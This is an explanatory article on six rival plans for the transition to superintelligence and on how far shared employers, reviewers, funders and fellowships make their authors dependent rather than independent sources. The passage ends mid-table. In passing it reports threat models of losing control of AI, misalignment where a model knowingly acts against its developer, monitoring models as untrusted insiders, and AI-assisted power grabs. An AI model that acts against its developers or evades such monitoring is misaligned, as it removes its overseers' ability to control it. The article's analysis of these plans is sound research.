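# Shared careers, co-authors and reviewers behind rival AI transition plans, and how many independent sources they represent

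## The rival plans and why their independence matters

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. Since 2024, company executives, nonprofit researchers and former employees of the leading laboratories have published competing transition plans, which are proposals for how companies or governments should act while AI advances from its present level to superintelligence.

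The plans disagree sharply about what to do but agree much more about the situation. Most of their authors think that superintelligence could be only years away, that AI will speed up its own development, and that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. An official who read six plans in a row might count this as six separate expert opinions in agreement. But many of the authors have shared employers and funders and have read one another's drafts, so some of the agreement may come from talking to the same people. A reader can partly work out how many independent opinions the plans represent from the authors' published records and some statistics.

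### Six plans

The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2025 four members of its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took), require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips and outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence.

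The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has published two documents that count as one source. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, forecasts a race between AI companies that ends either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. The companion *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the US and China strike a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and companies in many countries advance slowly together, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Four of its six authors (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean) also wrote *AI 2027*; the other two are Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

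The oldest of the six plans, *Situational Awareness*, dates from June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024), who had previously worked at OpenAI, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He advised securing the laboratories' secrets and keeping the free world ahead of China, and he expected the US government to be running its own AI project by 2027 or 2028.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a plan based on deterrence. When it was published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centers, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They want governments to keep it stable, keep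 chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthen their own industries.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes as chief executive of Anthropic and commits the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei then wants AI companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI with nothing to slow it.

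Google DeepMind's plan has thirty authors and the narrowest scope. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer can guard against misuse, where people use AI for harmful ends, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They would train the model under AI-assisted oversight, then restrict and monitor it as if it were an untrusted insider. The plan does not cover governance, which they treat as the other half of the problem, or novel risks from superintelligence, which they leave to future work.

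### What they dispute and what they share

| Plan | Recommended course | Who has to act | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Halt, possibly for decades | A coalition led by the US and China | Could yield far superhuman AI within months or a few years |
| AI Futures Project | Slow down until 2040 | The US and China, then other states | Leads to disaster if the race continues |
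| Aschenbrenner | Race, and stay ahead of China | The US government | Could pack a decade of progress into a year |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Deter bids for dominance | States | One of the ways to lose control |
| Amodei | Pace, without halting | Companies, then democracies, then the world | Already starting |
| Shah and colleagues | Build, with technical safeguards | The developer | Plausible |

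MIRI and the AI Futures Project look closest, since both want a verified deal between Washington and Beijing, but they disagree about how to use the time it would provide. Scher and colleagues point out that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. The smallest cluster of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate, by a factor of 243 over five years, and eventually home computers would be dangerous. This is why they would ban research. Plan A would instead open the research to everyone. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

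Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote some of Plan A's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why not to wait longer than 2040. Arms control deals tend to collapse. The AI Futures Project also estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state secretly training AI on the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to produce results within a decade or two. Plan A would pause AI development in the mid-2030s with AIs at the level of top human experts, confine them to guarded data centers and have them work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want.

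Scher and colleagues had already considered a version of this idea, which they described as a hope of the AI companies. They conceded that it might work if the field were far more cautious than it is today, but still called it "an irresponsible gamble". The disagreement is mainly about whether the deal would collapse before alignment is solved, and nobody has much evidence on how long either would take.

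The dispute between racing and deterring differs because both sides start from the same belief, that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Aschenbrenner holds that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and concludes that the free world must have it first. Hendrycks and colleagues also think it could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, but conclude that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to gain one. If the dominance doctrine is false, both plans lose much of their support.

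In the November essay, Amodei rejects pausing or stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei also thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By contrast, Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop early because nobody can predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt the voluntary route altogether and write that voluntary industry pauses cannot change the military race. Amodei's plan does begin with a voluntary step, though the later ones need governments. Shah and colleagues set no calendar limit on the speed of progress, but their plan requires that capabilities not leap ahead of the computing power and research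 effort going in, so that a developer can test its safeguards along the way.

The plans have much in common. *AI 2040* expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Shah and colleagues find powerful AI plausible by 2030. Scher and colleagues give no date but warn that the time may be short, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. All six plans treat losing control of AI as a real danger, and five make relations between the US and China central. The sixth, Google DeepMind's, is about engineering.

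### When several sources are one source

Three newspapers that report a minister's resignation count as one source if they all printed the same news agency's report. If the agency's correspondent misheard, all three are wrong, yet someone who reads all three will feel surer than someone who reads one.

Suppose a newspaper doing its own reporting and the news agency each get such a story wrong one time in ten. Three newspapers that reported it separately would all be wrong one time in a thousand, but three that reprinted the agency's story would all be wrong one time in ten. That is as often as a single newspaper, so the second and third add no evidence. Real newspapers usually fall somewhere in between, because an editor may call the ministry before printing the agency's story.

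The reception of Plan A is an example of this. Axios covered the plan in an article based around interviews with Kokotajlo and Larsen. Kokotajlo was also the guest on a long 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander argued for the plan at length in a blog post and disclosed his part in writing it. Anyone who came across the idea of a verified US–China slowdown in all three places had heard the same group's argument each time.

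Shared wording can also come from a single source. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took up the phrase a week later in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, and Amodei used it in a title in September. Both took it from the letter, so their shared wording isn't evidence that they reached the same view independently. They also mean slightly different things by it. Lifland and colleagues mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a country. Amodei means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it.

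Three terms help separate what a reader can look up from what a reader has to infer. The first, a tie, is a documented professional link between people who wrote different plans, such as a shared employer, fellowship, funder, co-author or reviewer. In the MIRI draft, for example, Scher and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Larsen for feedback on earlier versions, and add that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the result. Ties are ordinary in a small field and are not evidence that anyone acted in bad faith or got anything wrong.

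A lineage is a group of plans whose authors are so closely tied that a reader should not count their judgments separately. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* clearly belong to the same lineage. For most other plans, the grouping depends on how close we decide the ties must be.

Error correlation is the degree to which two plans tend to be wrong about the same things, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If two of the newspapers are each wrong one time in ten, both are wrong together 1% of the time at an error correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5, and 10% at 1. (If each errs with probability p and the correlation is r, both err with probability p² + r·p·(1 − p).) The value of a second opinion depends on this correlation, but it is hard to observe for transition plans. Most of what they predict has not happened yet, so there is no long record of hits and misses to compare.

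Ties are therefore an imperfect proxy for how likely plans are to be wrong together. Scher and colleagues had two of Plan A's future authors among their readers but still reached a different view on how long to wait. Two plans can also go wrong together for reasons that no list of ties would show. MIRI's team relies on the computation needed for training falling threefold each year. Aschenbrenner uses nearly the same figure in *Situational Awareness*, where he puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year. An error in that number would undermine the reasoning of both plans, even though MIRI's calls for a halt and Aschenbrenner's for a race.

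The authors also write in reply to one another. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), posted the day after *AI 2040* came out, links to *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and an earlier essay by Amodei as other proposals, and objects that nobody has developed any of them into a detailed scenario. It also lists an indefinite halt, "Plan S", among the options that might compete with Plan A. Someone who reads rival plans before writing a new one has not worked in isolation from them, even if the new plan rejects them.

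### Why there is no single count

The number of lineages among the six plans depends on which ties count. If only shared authorship counts, there are six, with *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* already merged. If feedback on a draft counts too, the MIRI treaty joins Plan A and five remain. If past employment at OpenAI also counts, Aschenbrenner joins the same group, as does Amodei, who worked there until 2020, and at most three remain. Treating everyone who once worked at OpenAI as a single source is surely too coarse, but looking only at title pages would miss Alexander's share in Plan A.

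The number of independent sources also depends on the question. All six plans lean toward yes on whether AI could soon speed up its own development, so it matters a great deal whether six groups reached that conclusion separately or only two did. Shah and colleagues offer no opinion on whether the US and China should sign a treaty to halt large training runs, which leaves at most five independent sources on that question. *AI 2027* is a forecast that ends in catastrophe, and *AI 2040* is a recommendation that ends well, so their different endings don't contradict each other.

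The same people can be more useful as sources on one question than on another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, and then asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. The three men lead rival companies, and each knows his own from the inside, so they are useful sources on whether companies could slow down. Their agreement adds less on who should be in charge of the slowdown, because all three speak as heads of AI companies.

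## Employers that several plans' authors have in common

Past jobs are the easiest ties to check, because employers and authors usually publish them. Two plans share an employer if at least one signatory of each has worked there. By that rule, OpenAI connects three of the six plans (the AI Futures Project's, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's), and MIRI connects its own treaty to the AI Futures Project's plan. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has worked for both OpenAI and MIRI, so four of the six plans form one connected group. Google DeepMind's plan and *Superintelligence Strategy* are outside this group, unless all of Google counts as one employer.

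The chain shows where views could have passed from one author to another, but it is little evidence of whether they did. Knowing when people were at each employer, what they worked on and how they left helps to judge that.

### OpenAI

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, introduced Dario Amodei at a March 2025 event as a former vice president of research at OpenAI who had helped develop the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript* (2025). Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders all left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart from May 2026, and OpenAI alumni now work in several of Anthropic's departments.

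Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, was a governance researcher at OpenAI, where he worked on scenario planning, according to the AI Futures Project's staff page. According to the project's blog, he left a philosophy PhD for AI Impacts, moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and then to OpenAI, and quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). Neither page gives dates, so it is unclear from them whether he overlapped at OpenAI with Amodei, who had left by the end of 2020.

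Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lists "direct experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the plan, along with tabletop exercises and conversations with company experts and policymakers. Larsen, the lead author, also did contract work for OpenAI at some point, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* page.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and had left by June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, he separates the essay from that job, saying it draws on public information, his own ideas, "general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". He dedicates the essay to Ilya Sutskever and thanks Sutskever and Jan Leike, among others, for formative discussions. Neither signed any of the six plans, so they do not add an employer tie between the plans.

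These three plans recommend a verified slowdown, a race and a paced advance, so their authors cannot all be following a strategy they learned at OpenAI. The plans agree more on the premise that AI will soon speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues also accept that premise, though none of those four authors mentions OpenAI in a published biography, and Shah and colleagues find the premise plausible. OpenAI is therefore probably not the only source of this belief.

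Aschenbrenner and Amodei make steeper forecasts than Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Both have worked at OpenAI, which may have influenced their forecasts. The dates could also explain the difference, at least in Amodei's case, because he was writing in 2026 about systems that Shah and colleagues had not yet seen. Three plans are too few to separate the two explanations.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

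The MIRI treaty's four authors came to the institute's Technical Governance Team by different routes. MIRI's team page lists start dates for two of them. Peter Barnett, a physicist by training, joined MIRI in December 2022 and worked on technical alignment before turning to governance. Aaron Scher joined in July 2024 after doing independent alignment research. Lisa Thiergart, who is not one of the four authors, founded the team in February 2024.

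David Abecassis previously worked in commercial video games, where he was the lead designer of the strategy game Teamfight Tactics. Brian Abeyta has worked for two decades on nonproliferation and the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Brian Abeyta* page lists Sandia National Laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the State Department and the White House National Security Council, where he was director for Pakistan. He is also an adjunct adviser to the Institute for Security and Technology. None of these employers appears in the AI Futures Project's staff biographies.

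The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on inspections and export controls, which fits Abeyta's career. But the paper marks all four authors as equal contributors, so it doesn't show who supplied which part. It is also hard to attribute the treaty to a single workplace's habits of thought, because two of the authors learned their trades elsewhere.

Larsen came to MIRI through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He took part in summer 2022 and again in winter 2023, when Nate Soares of MIRI was his mentor, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen* page. He continued that work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. His time at MIRI is described as "a stint" in the notes to an episode of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show podcast.

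Plan A has six authors and the treaty has four, which makes 24 possible pairs of colleagues across the two plans. Published dates make an overlap at MIRI likely for only one pair, Larsen and Barnett. Scher came later, to a team that did not exist when Larsen was there. A table of plans and employers, with a 1 for each documented link and a 0 where none is documented, would show a 1 under MIRI for both plans, the same result as if all ten people had worked there together for years.

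People can also share an employer's ideas without having met there. Scher and colleagues open the treaty with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues then ask what governments should do if the book is right. Soares also mentored Larsen, who is as worried as Scher and colleagues about an uncontrolled race. But Larsen did not adopt MIRI's recommendation, and the plan he led ends with humanity building superintelligence in 2040.

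Larsen is what network researchers call a bridge author, someone whose links join groups that would otherwise be separate or far apart. Without him, the published biographies show no job connecting the MIRI treaty to any of the other plans in the chain. That connection depends on one short job, which is weak evidence for counting the four plans together.

### Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith were senior staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, before they joined Anthropic. Neither signed any of the six plans, but they are included here because they now help write Anthropic's policies and have described their moves in unusual detail.

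Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. In *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Open Philanthropy credits him with doing "far more than any other individual" to establish its culture, values and institutional views. Karnofsky wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving because his work no longer involved much grantmaking. At Carnegie, he planned to study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early signs of them and how to protect against them.

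In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the basic idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company states the safeguards it needs before its models become more dangerous. Anthropic adopted such a policy. Karnofsky began advising the company on it about a year later, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research center GovAI also says Karnofsky led the work, and dates the release to 24 February 2026.

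The new version of the policy moves away from the impression that Anthropic had committed to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky had pushed for that change for about a year. Part of the reasoning is that a careful company gains little by slowing down while others carry on. The policy comes from the same company as Amodei's essays, so it wouldn't count as a seventh source. It does show how a company can adopt an outside idea as policy, and how someone who helped invent the idea can later change it from within.

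#### Carlsmith's account of the move

Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on 3 November 2025, between working at the two organizations. Carlsmith had joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019, after a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy was then setting up its Worldview Investigations team, which Carlsmith later led. The team's task was to examine and write down the beliefs that guided the organization's choice of causes, above all those about AI.

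The team summarized the hypotheses it was testing as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" and produced reports on each. Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Carlsmith wrote about when powerful AI might arrive. Davidson also wrote about how quickly it would then improve and how far it could speed up economic growth. Carlsmith and others wrote about how it could end in catastrophe. The team wanted a thoughtful outsider to be able to follow its reasoning and say where it went wrong, even without trusting the organization.

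Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design the document that sets out the character and values of its AI model, Claude, and to see how a frontier company works after years of writing about such companies from a distance. In a post about the move, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Carlsmith writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of these companies try. One reader, Greg Colbourn, commented that the post read as a full justification for *not* taking the job.

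Several of Carlsmith's doubts about working at Anthropic concern independence. One is that the company already employs too many people who worry about AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and make people in the field less willing to criticize it. Carlsmith agrees that this is a real concern and accepts adding to it, because the particular job seemed a better fit at Anthropic than anywhere else.

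Working at the company might also change what employees believe. Carlsmith calls it a possible echo chamber and notes that people absorb the views around them. To guard against this, Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who think differently and to arrange personal finances so that leaving would be easy. Carlsmith also thinks it helped to have published so many opinions before joining. But Carlsmith declines to rule out moving closer to the views of other staff, on the reasonable ground that they might be right.

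Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance on what Carlsmith may say publicly. The company has to approve public writing about Carlsmith's work there. Carlsmith can write freely about everything else, as long as it is clear that the views are personal. Carlsmith also keeps the communications staff informally updated about planned writing on AI. Carlsmith admits that social pressure could still have an effect that no such agreement covers.

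#### Three people, one employer

Amodei, Karnofsky and Carlsmith all work for Anthropic, and they disagree about slowing down. Amodei rejected a pause in his November essay. Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, favored global restraint, enforced if necessary, until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. Carlsmith also thought Anthropic might have to drop out of the race on its own. Karnofsky opposed committing the company to that, and did not see the race as a coordination problem. Seven months after Karnofsky's post, Amodei asked AI companies in democracies to coordinate on the rate of progress.

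This gap may have narrowed since. The three texts span an eventful year, and Carlsmith's describes his views before he started at Anthropic. But a table that recorded only employers would group all three together. Before accepting the job, Carlsmith expected to be substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical Anthropic employee.

Anthropic also employs Evan Hubinger, who once worked at MIRI. Carlsmith mentions him as one of the people doing valuable safety work at Anthropic. Hubinger signed none of the six plans either, so his career connects the two organizations but not their plans.

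### Smaller institutes, and Google

Before OpenAI, Kokotajlo worked at two small research groups. One was the Center on Long-Term Risk, co-founded by Jonas Vollmer, who was chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project when *AI 2027* came out, according to the project's *About Us* page. Vollmer also gave feedback throughout the writing of the scenario. This is a close tie, but it is within the group behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which already count as one source. It does not link them more closely to any other plan.

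AI Impacts is indirectly connected to the MIRI treaty. Harlan Stewart, MIRI's head of outreach, was a researcher at AI Impacts until 2024 and co-authored its survey of thousands of AI researchers, according to MIRI's *Harlan Stewart* page. Stewart did not sign the treaty, but Scher and colleagues cite the survey in it for the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They could have cited it without knowing anyone at AI Impacts, as many others have. Ideas spread much further through published work than through shared employers, and a table of employers doesn't show that influence.

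The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, appears in one biography, Barnett's. Before moving to MIRI, Barnett worked there on reward learning, in which an AI system infers what people want. None of the biographies that MIRI and the AI Futures Project have published mentions the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

Both institutes could still connect Google DeepMind's plan to the others. Shah and colleagues list Google DeepMind as the only affiliation for all thirty authors, and note that one of them, Vladimir Mikulik, did the work while employed there. The title page doesn't list earlier jobs, so it can't show whether any of the thirty came from Berkeley or Oxford. The entry for both institutes should therefore be blank, because a 0 would mean that someone had checked all thirty careers and found no connection.

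The blank matters because a single former colleague of Barnett's among the thirty would add Google DeepMind's plan to the chain, making five plans out of six. Suppose that any given safety researcher has a 5% chance of having worked at a particular institute. A plan with one author then has a 5% chance of a link to it, a plan with six has a 26% chance, and a plan with thirty has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰). Because longer author lists are more likely to produce a link by chance, a link through one author in thirty is much weaker evidence about a plan than a link through its only author.

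Google can be counted as one employer or several. Before OpenAI, Amodei worked at Google Brain, a research laboratory that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. Eric Schmidt, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, used to run Google. Counting Google as one employer ties those two plans to Google DeepMind's and so connects all six. That connection is not evidence of a single source, because Amodei had left Google Brain years before Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, and a chief executive does not share a workplace with a research team in any useful sense. It is therefore better to record the laboratory than the parent company.

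### How a workplace could pass on its assumptions

A shared employer influences plans most directly through documents that everyone at the workplace reads. Open Philanthropy's reports, for example, address questions that transition plans depend on, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will progress and how dangerous it will be. Their influence also continues after staff leave. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, which the research organization Forethought published after Davidson moved there in early 2025. According to Carlsmith, much of the initial thinking had happened at Open Philanthropy. Counting the two organizations as separate sources on that subject would therefore count some of the same work twice.

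Anthropic's employees all hear the same arguments from its chief executive, Amodei. Every two weeks Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document on product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, according to PureSource News, a news aggregator. Amodei also said in an interview that keeping the company's culture good takes up a third or more of the job. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside Amodei's earlier essay on AI policy. Anyone who works there for a year will have heard the case for Amodei's strategy about 25 times and, even if they reject it, will know it better than any rival strategy.

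Internal forecasts are harder to trace. Employees of a frontier company see results and schedules months before the public does, and usually may not cite them afterward. Two former colleagues could both rely on the same unpublished projection, and their footnotes would not show it. Aschenbrenner's list of the kinds of sources behind *Situational Awareness* excludes internal forecasts, but it includes San Francisco gossip, which presumably starts with someone's employer. The AI Futures Project says that experience at OpenAI informed its plan, without saying which parts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two plans rely on the same internal forecast.

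Shared vocabulary is easier to see. Aschenbrenner's chapter on controlling AI systems smarter than people is called "Superalignment", the name of the OpenAI team. That name can encourage people to see the problem as a distinct technical task that a capable team can finish. Aschenbrenner does call the problem solvable, though he says it could easily go wrong in a rapid intelligence explosion. MIRI's authors, who learned the subject elsewhere, think the field is too young and the problem too hard for anyone to count on solving it in time.

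Finally, colleagues can share views because they already held them when they were hired. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to work together homophily. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because its attitude to safety was closer to Carlsmith's own. Kokotajlo published a scenario covering 2022 to 2026 in 2021, before OpenAI employed him to work on scenarios, so he may well have brought the method with him.

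An employer that hires only people who share a view can make their agreement on it uninformative, even if each of them reached it independently before being hired. If 30% of AI researchers thought AI would automate AI research within a few years, and one laboratory hired only from that group, any six plans by its former employees would agree on the point, whether or not it was true. A reader who saw only those six plans would mistake the agreement for a consensus among researchers, because the other 70% had been excluded from the sample.

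*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, includes "not enough independent thought" among the mistakes attributed to the movement. The interviewer sought a range of opinions and backgrounds but warned that the sample might not be representative. It includes no MIRI staff because none of those approached was available. The complaint is about the whole movement, so it is not evidence against any one employer.

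### What weakens the inference

A shared employer is weakest as evidence of a common source when people's time there overlapped only briefly or not at all. Larsen's time at MIRI was brief and came before the team behind the treaty existed. Amodei's group had left OpenAI by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT and more than three before *Situational Awareness*. A company can change a great deal in that time, so OpenAI may have been a quite different workplace by then.

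Colleagues can also work on different problems in separate teams. Kokotajlo planned scenarios in governance, Aschenbrenner worked on controlling advanced models and Amodei ran research. They would have read different documents and answered to different managers. Such separation is less likely in a small organization. A shared year on Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, whose purpose was to write down common beliefs, is stronger evidence that two people share views than a shared year at a company of thousands.

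Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in protest at its conduct, and the AI Futures Project now argues against the course that OpenAI and its rivals are on. A table of employers would count his time there as a link between his plan and those of other OpenAI alumni. The link still matters, because someone can reject an employer's strategy and keep its estimate of how fast AI is moving, and Kokotajlo's alarm makes most sense if that estimate was roughly right. Leaving in protest is therefore better evidence that someone's recommendations are independent of the employer's than that their forecasts are.

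The best test would compare what people wrote before and after they took a job, but few authors make that possible. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is one starting point. Carlsmith's post, written a couple of weeks before the new job began, is a better one because it lists opinions in detail, including some that the new employer might not like. If Carlsmith publishes a full transition plan in a few years, readers could check which of those opinions have changed and whether they moved toward Amodei's.

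For now, the employer records support a modest grouping of the plans. The AI Futures Project's plan has the most employer ties to other plans, through two people. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans are both tied to it through OpenAI. The MIRI treaty's link is weaker because it depends on Larsen alone. In the table below, "undated" means that the staff pages and biographies give no years.

| Employer | Person and role | Years | Plan signed |
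|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amodei, vice president of research | Until 2020 | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Parts 1 and 2 |
| OpenAI | Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Undated | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* |
| OpenAI | Aschenbrenner, Superalignment team | Left by June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* |
| OpenAI | Larsen, contractor | Undated | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* |
| MIRI | Larsen, safety researcher | Around 2023 | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* |
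| MIRI | Barnett, researcher | From December 2022 | MIRI treaty |
| MIRI | Scher, researcher | From July 2024 | MIRI treaty |
| MIRI | Abecassis, researcher; Abeyta, senior policy advisor | Undated | MIRI treaty |
| Open Philanthropy | Karnofsky, co-founder | Left before 2025 | None of the six |
| Open Philanthropy | Carlsmith, researcher and team lead | 2019 to October 2025 | None of the six |
| Anthropic | Amodei, chief executive | Since its founding | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Parts 1 and 2 |
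| Anthropic | Karnofsky, lead on its scaling policy | From January 2025 | None of the six |
| Anthropic | Carlsmith, work on Claude's character | From November 2025 | None of the six |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Kokotajlo; Vollmer, co-founder | Undated | *AI 2027* (Vollmer gave feedback), *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo only) |
| AI Impacts | Kokotajlo | Undated | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Barnett, reward learning | Before December 2022 | MIRI treaty; Google DeepMind's plan left blank |
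| Future of Humanity Institute | Nobody in the MIRI or AI Futures Project biographies | – | Google DeepMind's plan left blank |
| **No shared laboratory found** | Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | At publication, April 2025 | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| **No shared laboratory found** | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | At publication, March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* |

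## Fellowships, funders and shared offices

Many people enter AI safety and AI policy through a fellowship, a short program in which a newcomer works under an experienced mentor. Three of Plan A's six authors have done one. Thomas Larsen and Brendan Halstead were fellows at MATS, and Halstead and Romeo Dean were fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with offices in Washington and London. A few philanthropies pay for much of this training, and some of them also fund the organizations that hire the graduates.

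### From application to first job

About 2,200 people applied to MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. On the experimental research track, about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked their own applicants, and the highest-ranked received the offers.

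MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, according to the program's website. The first paper often comes after that. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 33% to 40% of respondents from the two latest cohorts had published something since the program, compared with 64% to 83% from the four cohorts before them. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the true rates are probably lower. By early 2026 the program had taken 446 fellows, and about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, according to MATS.

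IAPS runs a fellowship that trains people for policy work. Staff suggest a mentor for each fellow, but the mentor decides whether to accept, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Some fellows write a report, and others run workshops or draft memos. Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and is now a researcher at IAPS. The AI Futures Project is first on IAPS's list of think tanks that have hired former fellows.

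The Horizon Fellowship places AI and biotechnology specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It placed more than 80 people between 2022 and its 2026 cohort, according to the Horizon Institute's *Senior Program Associate* advertisement. The institute's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reports that more than 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

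The research organization RAND runs a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Fellows must be able to get a government security clearance, according to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website. RAND says alumni of the center that runs the fellowship have gone to the National Security Council, Congress, the American and British AI safety institutes, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

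The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote, so people can do it alongside a job or a degree. About 1,500 people applied for spring 2026, and that round's mentors came from MIRI, RAND and Google DeepMind, among others. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* asks mentors for roughly the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone who finishes MATS can soon be mentoring at SPAR. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has found that about 80 people from its programs went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations.

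| Program | Length | Pay | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, extendable | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | About 120 offers, summer 2026 |
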